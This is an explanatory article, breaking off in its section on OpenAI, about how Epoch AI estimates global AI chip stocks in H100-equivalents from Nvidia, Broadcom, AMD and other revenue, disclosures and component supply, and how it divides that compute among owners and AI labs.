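# Estimating installed AI compute from chip shipments, vendor revenue and company filings

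## What is being counted, and how much AI compute is there?

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to develop and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which companies install in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. They use these chips for research, training new models, and inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

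The supply of these chips limits how much AI work the world can do, but nobody publishes a worldwide count, so anyone who wants one has to infer it. Nvidia, the largest vendor, reports revenue every quarter but only occasionally says how many chips it has shipped. Google does not disclose its TPU volumes. Amazon has disclosed a volume for only one generation of its AI chips, Trainium2.

The fullest public attempt to estimate AI compute comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and maintains three linked datasets. AI Chip Sales, launched in January 2026, estimates how many AI chips the main designers have delivered and their total computing power. AI Chip Owners, from April 2026, divides the chips among the companies that own them. AI Chip Users, from September 2026, estimates how much compute five leading AI developers can use, whoever owns it. According to Epoch AI's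 *Methodology*, the sales estimates for Nvidia and its rival AMD start from reported revenue and an estimated price per chip, while those for other designers rely more on supplier accounts, company disclosures and analysts.

### The H100-equivalent

A bare count of chips would mislead, because a new chip can do more than ten times the work of an old or deliberately weakened one. Epoch therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The formula is

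H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

where 1,979 trillion is the H100's own rating. "8-bit" refers to a compact number format that AI developers now widely use for both training and inference. The ratings are for dense operations, which leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and cut its arithmetic speed to satisfy US export rules, so each H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e. Chinese customers bought an estimated 1,495,352 H20s, equivalent to 223,658 H100e. The table gives approximate ratios for some common chips, as implied by Epoch's data.

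| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | Nvidia | 2.5 |

The H20 also provides the strongest argument against measuring compute in H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100e throughout, for want of a better unit, but objects that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving models. To generate each piece of text, a chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but left it with ample memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. If one H20 counted as one H100 for this kind of work, Chinese purchases of the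 H20 would be worth nearly seven times their H100e figure. The world total at the end of 2025 would rise by only about 6%, so the objection matters a good deal for estimates of China's compute and much less for the global stock.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes H100e as "an imperfect proxy" that rests on paper specifications, but defends it because operations per second is the most useful single measure of a device whose purpose is to perform operations. Using 8-bit rather than another number format seldom changes the ratios between chips much, since a chip's peak speed usually rises in proportion as the numbers get shorter.

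In November 2026 the group introduced a second measure. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic. Li applied this measure to the sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e therefore understates how quickly the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing, but it remains the unit of nearly all the published totals.

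### Sold, running, owned and used

A single chip can appear in all three datasets. For example, Amazon built a campus in Indiana for the AI developer Anthropic. AI Chip Sales counts each Trainium2 chip there once it is delivered, AI Chip Owners assigns it to Amazon, and AI Chip Users assigns it to Anthropic. Adding Amazon's total from the second dataset to Anthropic's total from the third would count the chip twice. The distinction between owners and users matters most for Anthropic and OpenAI, which, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own enormous fleets, but their frontier AI labs get only part of them.

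The sales figures count chips that are ready to install, but some of those chips are still in boxes or in buildings that don't have power yet. Epoch also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, so the compute stock, the total computing power of all AI chips delivered up to a given date, can only rise.

Ignoring retirements has little effect on the total for now. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts three to six years, and most of the stock is much younger than that. Epoch's quarterly table, from a January 2026 model run, puts total sales at about 0.28 million H100e in 2022 and about 1.3 million in 2023, together about 8% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Even if every chip from before 2024 had been scrapped, which is very unlikely, the total would change little by the standards of these estimates. Retirements would matter more if sales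 growth slowed and the average chip grew older.

Deployment lag, the time between a vendor booking a sale and the chip running in a data centre, makes a far larger difference. Epoch AI accounts for it by using cumulative sales from an earlier date, so with a one-quarter lag, the chips running at the end of December are those sold by the end of September. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and about 16 million one quarter earlier. A one-quarter lag therefore leaves about 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and a two-quarter lag leaves about 12 million.

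The effect is large because the stock is growing fast. A stock that triples every year grows by a factor of about 1.3 in a quarter and 1.7 in half a year, and a lag of that length divides the total in operation by the same factor. The choice of lag also changes every company's apparent share. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100e is under 9% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, but 11% of the total in operation with a one-quarter lag and 14% with a two-quarter lag.

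There is little direct evidence on how long the lag is. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install before it earned money. By late 2025 it described the wait as a matter of weeks. The full lag is longer than the installation time, because Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers and may book the revenue before the cloud company has received anything. CoreWeave's experience is also weak evidence about new sites that are still waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats the lag as uncertain, with a range of half a quarter to two quarters and a midpoint of about one. The 16 million figure is best read as a reference case within that range.

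### World totals

Epoch AI's estimates began in October 2024 with the narrower question of how many chips the largest technology companies owned. While working on it, Epoch estimated that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s between the start of 2022 and mid-2024. Its crude method treated every Nvidia AI chip sold in 2022 as an A100 and every later one as an H100, and compared chips on 16-bit operations.

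The simplifications made little difference. In the January 2026 table, which separates the chip models and uses 8-bit ratings, Nvidia's sales from 2022 to June 2024 sum to about 2.6 million H100e. Adding a month at the following quarter's rate, to reach the end of Nvidia's fiscal quarter in July, brings the total to about 2.9 million. Both estimates start from Nvidia's reported revenue, so their agreement tests the simplifications but not the revenue method itself.

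In a second early estimate, from February 2025, Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019, and that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, made up 77% of the total. The newer figure, for all major designers since 2022, is about 3.3 times a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies the stock by 12 and the second by 36. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the older series includes the slower years before ChatGPT and leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips. The newer rate may also be slightly too high, because its coverage starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest, and leaving out older chips makes the starting total too low.

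The first estimate for the whole world came with the launch of AI Chip Sales, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026. The estimate put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e, with Nvidia accounting for over 60% and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. At full load the chips alone would draw more than 10 gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* compares to twice the average consumption of New York City. The 10-gigawatt figure adds up each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw continuously. Servers, networking and cooling bring a working data centre's needs to about twice that of its chips, so running all the chips at once would take something over 20 gigawatts.

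The total leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, as well as those from smaller Chinese designers. Epoch tracks Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and, since the launch, the Chinese designer Cambricon. ChinaTalk's figures for eight of the omitted Chinese designers add up to about 160,000 H100e, less than 1% of the world stock.

Epoch has revised its data several times since the launch, sometimes upward and sometimes downward. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data, it raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36% in late January 2026 after reassessing how quickly Google moved to more advanced TPUs. In March, it cut its estimate for Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after a disclosure from Amazon, which removed roughly 0.7 million H100e. In April, it found that its ownership data had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice,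 an error of about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the total, that did not affect the sales figures. Revisions of this size are unsurprising given Epoch's stated uncertainty. Most of its 90% intervals (ranges that it believes have a 90% chance of containing the true value) run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Epoch is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Trainium.

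By May 2026, the estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e. Most of the increase over January's figure probably comes from new sales, since the May analysis estimated the stock at the end of September 2025 at about 16 million, close to the figure Epoch announced at the launch. The same analysis found that the stock tripled during 2025 and that the year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024.

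These numbers are roughly consistent. A tripling to 20 million in 2025 means the stock grew by about 13.3 million, from 6.7 million. Dividing that growth by 2.7 gives additions of about 4.9 million in 2024, which implies a stock of about 1.7 million at the end of 2023, close to the 1.6 million in the quarterly table.

For 2026 the published evidence consists mostly of growth rates. In October Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 arrived, the rate was about sixfold. They saw some signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter. Shipments of Google's chips were growing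 faster than the average. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, double the quarter before and more computing power than all the pre-2024 chips in Epoch's data combined.

These rates give a rough total for autumn 2026. About 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales then grew at 2.5 times a year, the first three quarters of 2026 added about 19 million, bringing the stock to about 39 million at the end of September. Li's 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute, if it describes the stock over the year to that date, gives about 42 million. Both totals are extrapolated from the same sales data and would be lower if growth slowed.

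A count of data centres seems to give a higher total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the more than 60 sites in a separate Epoch dataset as of July 2026 represented about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. These figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100e, even though the date is two months earlier. But the dataset includes sites still under construction, so this total is too high if the 12 million includes capacity that was not yet running.

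## How does a vendor's revenue become a number of chips?

For Nvidia, Google and AMD chips, Epoch AI divides revenue by price, separately for each chip model and each quarter:

units of a model = vendor's AI chip revenue × that model's share of the revenue ÷ its average selling price

For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its Blackwell generation in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each of these GPUs brought in $33,000 to $42,000. Dividing $11 billion by about $37,000, the middle of that range, gives roughly 295,000 GPUs. About 70% of the quarter fell in 2024, so if sales were steady, around 210,000 of those GPUs were sold in the last three months of that year. Epoch's January 2026 table lists 201,198 for those three months.

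Epoch takes Nvidia's revenue directly from the company's accounts, but has to estimate each chip model's share of that revenue and its price. It gives each estimate a range instead of a single value. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from every range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the central estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% interval.

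Epoch AI's *AI chips* dates its latest sales data update to 24 November 2026. The published explanation of the Nvidia model still uses revenue up to October 2025, so the figures below cover that period unless dated otherwise.

### Nvidia

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into Compute, which covers GPUs and the servers around them, and Networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect them. Epoch uses Compute revenue, which was $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024, $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025) and $111.0 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. Some of this comes from software and cloud services (about $2 billion in 2024), so Epoch counts 95–99% of it as hardware.

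Nvidia doesn't regularly break this revenue down by chip, but its executives give many hints on earnings calls. For instance, they said that Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of Compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025, and that the H20, the chip for China, brought in $4.6 billion that spring. Epoch fills the gaps with its own estimates. For simplicity, it also treats the H100 and its successor, the H200, as one product and ignores the L40, a lesser data-centre GPU.

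Prices come from press reports and analysts, who often disagree. In March 2024 CNBC reported that analysts put the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that Nvidia was selling it for $20,000 to $23,000. The table shows some of the price ranges Epoch chose and how many chips $1 billion of revenue implies at the midpoint of each.

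| Chip | Assumed price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | 82,000 | 26,000 |
| H20 (2024) | $10,000–15,000 | 82,000 | 12,000 |
| H100/H200 (2024) | $25,000–32,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | $33,000–42,000 | 27,000 | 67,000 |

An error in the assumed price causes a similar percentage error in the chip count. If the true price is 10% lower than Epoch thinks, Nvidia sold about 11% more chips than estimated. Errors in product mix are harder to spot. Moving $1 billion of revenue from the H100 to the GB200 lowers the number of chips by about 8,000 but raises their total computing power by about 32,000 H100e, so the chip count can look about right even when the compute total is substantially wrong.

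Nvidia sells some GPUs on their own and others inside complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server costs about 38% more than its GPUs alone. If Nvidia sold only servers, dividing its revenue by the price of a bare GPU would give far too many chips. But most buyers seem to get their servers from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro. A 2023 article estimated that Nvidia's own H100 servers made up 20% of its data-centre revenue, so server parts other than GPUs would account for less than 10% of that revenue.

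Blackwell is usually sold as the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis put the rack's price at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Nvidia counts part of that money as Networking revenue, which was 18% of its data-centre total at the time. Subtracting 18% from the SemiAnalysis figures gives about $36,000–40,000 per GPU. Epoch judged $35,000–40,000 to be a reasonable range but too narrow for a 90% interval, so it widened the range to $33,000–42,000, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening".

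### Testing the model against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October of that year, excluding sales to China. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, and Huang counted each die as a GPU, so his figure is 3 million chips by the usual count. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

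The model's total of 6.8 million chips is very close to Huang's 7 million. Its estimate of computing power is about 7% low, if every Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e, because it overcounts the weaker chips and undercounts the stronger ones.

Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap, because the model's 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, well short of 6 million. Epoch may have assigned too much of the 2025 revenue to Hopper, or overestimated Blackwell prices, perhaps because it priced every chip as part of a GB200 or GB300 system when some customers bought cheaper versions. Epoch's unit counts and prices imply Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion. For that revenue to cover 3 million chips, the average price would have to be about $33,000, compared with the roughly $39,000 that Epoch's assumptions imply.

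The Hopper figure looks better but is weaker evidence. Huang also said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, which fits most press reports from 2024 and 2025. But the Compute revenue that Epoch assigns to Hopper adds up to about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would mean 5 million chips, which Huang is unlikely to have described as 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would mean 4.2 million, but that price is higher than those in most of the reports.

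Some of the extra $26 billion could have come from server parts, software or the L40, though one analyst expected only $2–3 billion of L40 sales in 2023. Huang may also have rounded heavily. Epoch did not resolve the discrepancy and chose prices that give a chip count close to Huang's.

According to Epoch AI, its staff found a bug in January 2026 that had made the model's code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. With the bug fixed, the model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions and ended up with almost the same count as before. The Hopper estimate therefore agrees with Nvidia's disclosure partly because Epoch adjusted its prices in response to it. The Blackwell comparison is a fairer test, and the model's estimate there was off by 15%.

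Huang's figures are cumulative, so they also can't be used to check Epoch's timing, and they leave out China. The January table has about 963,000 H20s sold in 2024, close to the 1 million that Reuters attributed to analysts. But Epoch drew on the same Reuters report for its H20 price, so this is not much of a check either.

Chips that Nvidia has made but not sold don't appear in its revenue. Epoch AI's study of chip components cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. Counting them would add about 3.5% to the world's 20 million H100 equivalents.

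### Google's TPUs

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which turns the designs into finished chips and arranges their manufacture. Epoch can therefore estimate Google's spending on TPUs from Broadcom's revenue, after subtracting Broadcom's sales to other customers or for other purposes.

The steps were fairly reliable for fiscal 2024. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue and said that custom chips made up about 65–70% of it and networking the rest. That puts custom chip revenue at $8–8.5 billion, almost all of it from Google and Meta. Meta had to disclose its payments to Broadcom, about $987 million, because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting those payments leaves $7–7.5 billion from Google.

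For 2025, Epoch started from $20 billion of AI revenue and attributed 65% of it to custom chips and about 90% of that to Google, which gives roughly $12 billion. Other analysts estimated between $11 billion and $13 billion.

The price needs a different method from Nvidia's. Epoch estimates what a TPU costs to make by adding up its processor, memory, packaging and remaining parts, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

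price to Google = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600–5,500 to make. At a cost of $5,000 and a margin of 60%, Google would pay $12,500, which is close to Epoch's median of $12,000. At the same cost, the plausible margins of 50–65% give prices from $10,000 to about $14,300. Outside estimates vary just as widely. The Information reported $12,000 and one analyst estimated $13,000, but a research firm estimated only $8,000, even though its prices for three older TPUs closely matched Epoch's.

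One check suggests that Epoch AI can estimate a chip's manufacturing cost accurately. When the United States restricted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 inventory, which it valued at the cost of making it. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of the H20's manufacturing cost and got 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range that other reports had given. This supports the manufacturing cost estimate in the TPU calculation, but not the estimate of Broadcom's margin.

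The least certain input is probably the product mix. Google and Broadcom say little about how many of each TPU they make, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. Such conversations prompted its January 2026 revision, which raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only about 5%.

A TPU v6e costs Google about $4,100 and a v5e about $2,700, but the v6e does almost five times as many operations per second. A dollar of revenue therefore represents about three times as much computing power if Google spent it on the newer chip. Assigning more revenue to newer chips would by itself have lowered the estimated number of chips, but Epoch also reduced its estimate of Broadcom's margin, which lowers the estimated price of each chip. No disclosure prompted the revision or has confirmed it, so the new figure could be wrong by a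 similar amount.

Product mix still matters in the latest data. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* attributes part of the doubling in shipped computing power in the third quarter of 2026 to a shift towards more powerful TPUs, since the number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000.

Google's share of Broadcom's revenue has become harder to isolate. Subtracting one disclosed payment from Meta is no longer enough, because Broadcom now has more customers. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes rising shipments of TPUs for both Google and Anthropic, and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue has also grown. It reached $16.7 billion in the third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, more than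 in all of fiscal 2024.

The intervals are correspondingly wide. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI assumed that TPUs made up 85% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue and projected 441,000 units, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

### AMD

AMD sells its Instinct AI chips through the same division as its EPYC server processors, and reports one revenue figure for both. Epoch relies mainly on AMD's statement that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, out of $12.6 billion for the division. AMD also said that revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year, which helps divide the annual total among the quarters.

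The split is less certain for 2025, when export controls and weak demand for one model reduced sales. Epoch estimates second-quarter Instinct revenue at $0.8–1.3 billion, so the top of the range is about 60% above the bottom, even without counting uncertainty about prices or product mix. AMD is small compared with Nvidia, so this uncertainty has little effect on the world total.

### Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

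Amazon rents out its Trainium chips from its own data centres and does not publish a quarterly breakdown of what they earn. For its first estimate of the number of chips, Epoch used satellite images and company statements to estimate how many Trainium2 chips were running at two large sites Amazon had built for Anthropic, then scaled up to allow for chips elsewhere. This produced the figure of 2.5 million that Epoch later cut.

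On 5 February 2026, Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million chips had "landed". The word could mean that the chips were running or only that Amazon had received them, and the figure probably describes early February rather than the end of December. Epoch thinks these ambiguities might shift the number by about 10%, which is much less than the error in its own estimate, which had been 1.8 times too high.

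This error was larger than Epoch AI's usual intervals would suggest. Its January table gave no interval for Trainium2, but Epoch wrote in a note beside the figures that it was "relatively confident" that shipments in 2024 and 2025 exceeded 2 million.

The weak point was scaling up from the two sites to all Trainium2 chips. Epoch estimates that about 1 million chips were running at the sites, so the total depends on what fraction of all Trainium2 chips that was. Epoch's methodology now includes a version of the calculation in which the sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. This gives a total of 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3–2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range.

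A forecast based on manufacturing was more accurate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 Epoch now estimates for 2024 gives 1.4 million for the two years.

Epoch has neither suitable revenue figures nor a company count for Huawei, so it chooses among conflicting analyst estimates. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the much more powerful 910C. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, though it may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch adopted figures close to SemiAnalysis's, about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave more detail.

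That makes 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000–620,000. The interval looks too narrow. Bernstein's numbers would give about 390,000 H100e at Epoch's conversion rates, which is below the interval's lower bound. Epoch also describes its ranges for Huawei's unit counts as "relatively unprincipled".

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is unusual in publishing the number of chips it sells. Its annual report gives 117,436 for 2025. Epoch subtracts about 7,200 small chips for other devices, a figure it infers from that product line's revenue, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. With the number of chips already estimated, Epoch divides revenue by it to find the price, about $8,500. Each chip has only about a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so the total is under 30,000 H100e.

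### Checking the counts against component supply

Chip designers can't sell more chips than their suppliers have parts for. Epoch AI used this limit to examine its estimates for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It considered three inputs: the silicon wafers that hold the processors, high-bandwidth memory, and CoWoS, the TSMC process that joins processors and memory into one package.

The study takes its chip counts from AI Chip Sales, so it is not an independent count. It adds chips that were in stock or that export rules had blocked, then calculates how much of each component all these chips would have needed. It compares these amounts with separate estimates of supply based on TSMC's revenue, analysts' figures for packaging capacity and memory makers' statements about the size of their market.

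In 2025 the four designers' chips needed about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. The counts are therefore feasible, and the true total can't be much higher. If the designers had made 15% more chips of every kind, they would have needed all the CoWoS capacity and more memory than the industry produced. Wafer supply doesn't usefully limit the total, because AI chips used only about 10% of advanced wafers.

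However, memory supply doesn't set a minimum number of chips, and checking the total against it can miss a large error about one designer. Epoch wrongly counted 1.1 million Trainium2 chips, each with about as much memory as an H100, which has 80 gigabytes. At a typical $15 per gigabyte, their memory would have cost about $1.3 billion in a market worth $53 billion over 2024 and 2025, so the check would almost certainly have missed them. It can't settle the Blackwell gap either, because memory for the 460,000 chips that separate Epoch's count from Huang's would have cost $1–2 billion, less than the amount left over in 2025.

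Other analysts' estimates of each company's packaging use are more helpful for finding errors of this kind. For Nvidia in 2024, the bank JP Morgan estimated 192,000 CoWoS wafers and Epoch estimated 187,000. For AMD in 2025, the figures were 52,000 and 55,000. The gap is larger for Google's chips in 2024, at 70,000 wafers from JP Morgan and 51,000 from Epoch. JP Morgan's figure may be higher because it counts everything that Broadcom packaged, which may include chips for Meta. But JP Morgan's method isn't public, and Epoch's TPU count could also be too low.

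## How much compute does each company own, and how much does each AI lab use?

Epoch AI's sales figures show how many chips exist, but not who bought them. Ownership is easy to work out for custom chips because Google and Amazon rented out their own chips but did not sell them. Epoch AI therefore assigns every TPU delivered by the end of 2025 to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. This method stops working for TPUs in 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom.

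Nvidia's chips are harder to trace. Its biggest customers are the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centres: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Nvidia says roughly how much they buy as a group, but not how much each buys.

### Dividing up Nvidia's sales

Nvidia usually attributes about half of its data-centre revenue to its largest customers, but the companies it includes in that group change. For the quarter that ended in January 2025, it said that "large cloud service providers" brought in about 50%. Epoch takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A year later, Nvidia reported slightly over 50% for a group that also included Meta. Meta accounted for an estimated 13%, so the share of the other four had fallen to about 40%.

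Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide the total among companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google 5.6%. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch combines the estimates into rounded averages and divides them by 0.88, because data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue and hyperscalers presumably buy little else from it.

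| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch's estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch made the 2025 estimates by adjusting the older ones, because it found no new analyst figures. The 2024 shares of the four cloud companies add up to only 42%, so Epoch raised the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle to bring the total closer to the 50% that Nvidia reported for much of 2025.

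Epoch raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue after checking it against Meta's capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres. Epoch multiplied each company's assumed share by Nvidia's revenue to estimate the company's spending on Nvidia hardware, then compared that with its total capex. By this measure, Nvidia hardware had grown to about 30% of Microsoft's and Meta's capex in 2024. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capex in 2025 than in 2024, which seems unlikely during an AI building boom. A share of 13–14% removes this decline.

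This is a weak check. When Epoch instead estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capex, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, which doesn't support raising Meta's share. Capex is even less informative about the other large buyers, because Google also spends heavily on TPU data centres and a large part of Amazon's capex goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

A share of 7–8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, about 250,000 H100e were installed at a single campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies compute to OpenAI. This separate check makes a share much below 4% implausible, but it doesn't show that 7–8% is right.

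Shares of revenue aren't quite shares of chips, because hyperscalers pay less. SemiAnalysis reports that they get servers for 5–10% less than smaller cloud companies do. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and receive a discount d, the average price is (1 − hd) times the full price, while hyperscalers pay (1 − d) times the full price. Each dollar therefore buys them more chips than the average price would suggest, by a factor of

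(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h = 0.5 and a 10% discount (d = 0.1), the correction factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. With a 5% discount, it is about 1.03. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the shares, since raising Meta's share from 11% to 13% increases its chip count by 18%.

### Who owns the most

Google owned an estimated 4.98 million H100e (90% interval 4.25–5.85 million) at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI ranks Google first among owners because of its TPUs, which made up about 3.7 million of its H100e. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, a fifth of it in AMD chips.

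Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia compute, or about 8 million of 13 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 chips (about 0.9 million H100e) and Meta's AMD chips bring the hyperscalers' total to about 13 million H100e, roughly 65% of the world's 20 million.

Some of the rest belongs to Chinese companies, CoreWeave and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). But about a quarter of Nvidia's compute falls into an "Other" category that Epoch can't fully break down. It includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, and companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025.

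Epoch calculates "Other" by subtracting the chips of every named owner from the total. The Epoch AI changelog for the ownership data explains that it had not properly subtracted some of Oracle's chips, so it counted about 1 million H100e under both Oracle and "Other". Epoch corrected the error in April 2026.

Epoch AI points out that two companies' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which owns more Nvidia chips. This is because if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch thinks, most of its customers own more than Epoch thinks.

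### From megawatts to chips

CoreWeave is the largest and best documented of the cloud companies that specialise in AI. In its S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, CoreWeave reported in March 2025 that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts (MW) of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. In 2024 it therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts for each added GPU.

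Nearly all of these were H100s or H200s, which draw up to 700 watts each. The other half of the power goes to the rest of the server, networking and storage. Epoch AI had separately estimated 1,454 watts from the specifications of Nvidia's servers, which is within about 1% of the CoreWeave figure. The figure can also help estimate how many chips other AI companies have, because they disclose their power more often than their chips.

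For 2025, CoreWeave reported only its power, which reached 850 MW by the end of the year. Epoch assumed that CoreWeave bought chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and estimated it was running 781,000 H100e. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion over the year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

The 90% interval, 758,000–805,000 H100e, is probably too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the assumption on CoreWeave's purchases. One of Epoch's own cross-checks falls below it, since 850 MW would give only 734,000 H100e at the ratio of computing power to electricity estimated for the Abilene campus.

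### OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic don't own most of the chips they use, so ownership data is a poor guide to how much compute they use. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

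OpenAI has disclosed its year-end power capacity for three years: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that these figures mean IT power, the electricity that computing equipment draws, and a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other building loads. After small allowances for rounding and error, its median estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.95 GW of IT power.

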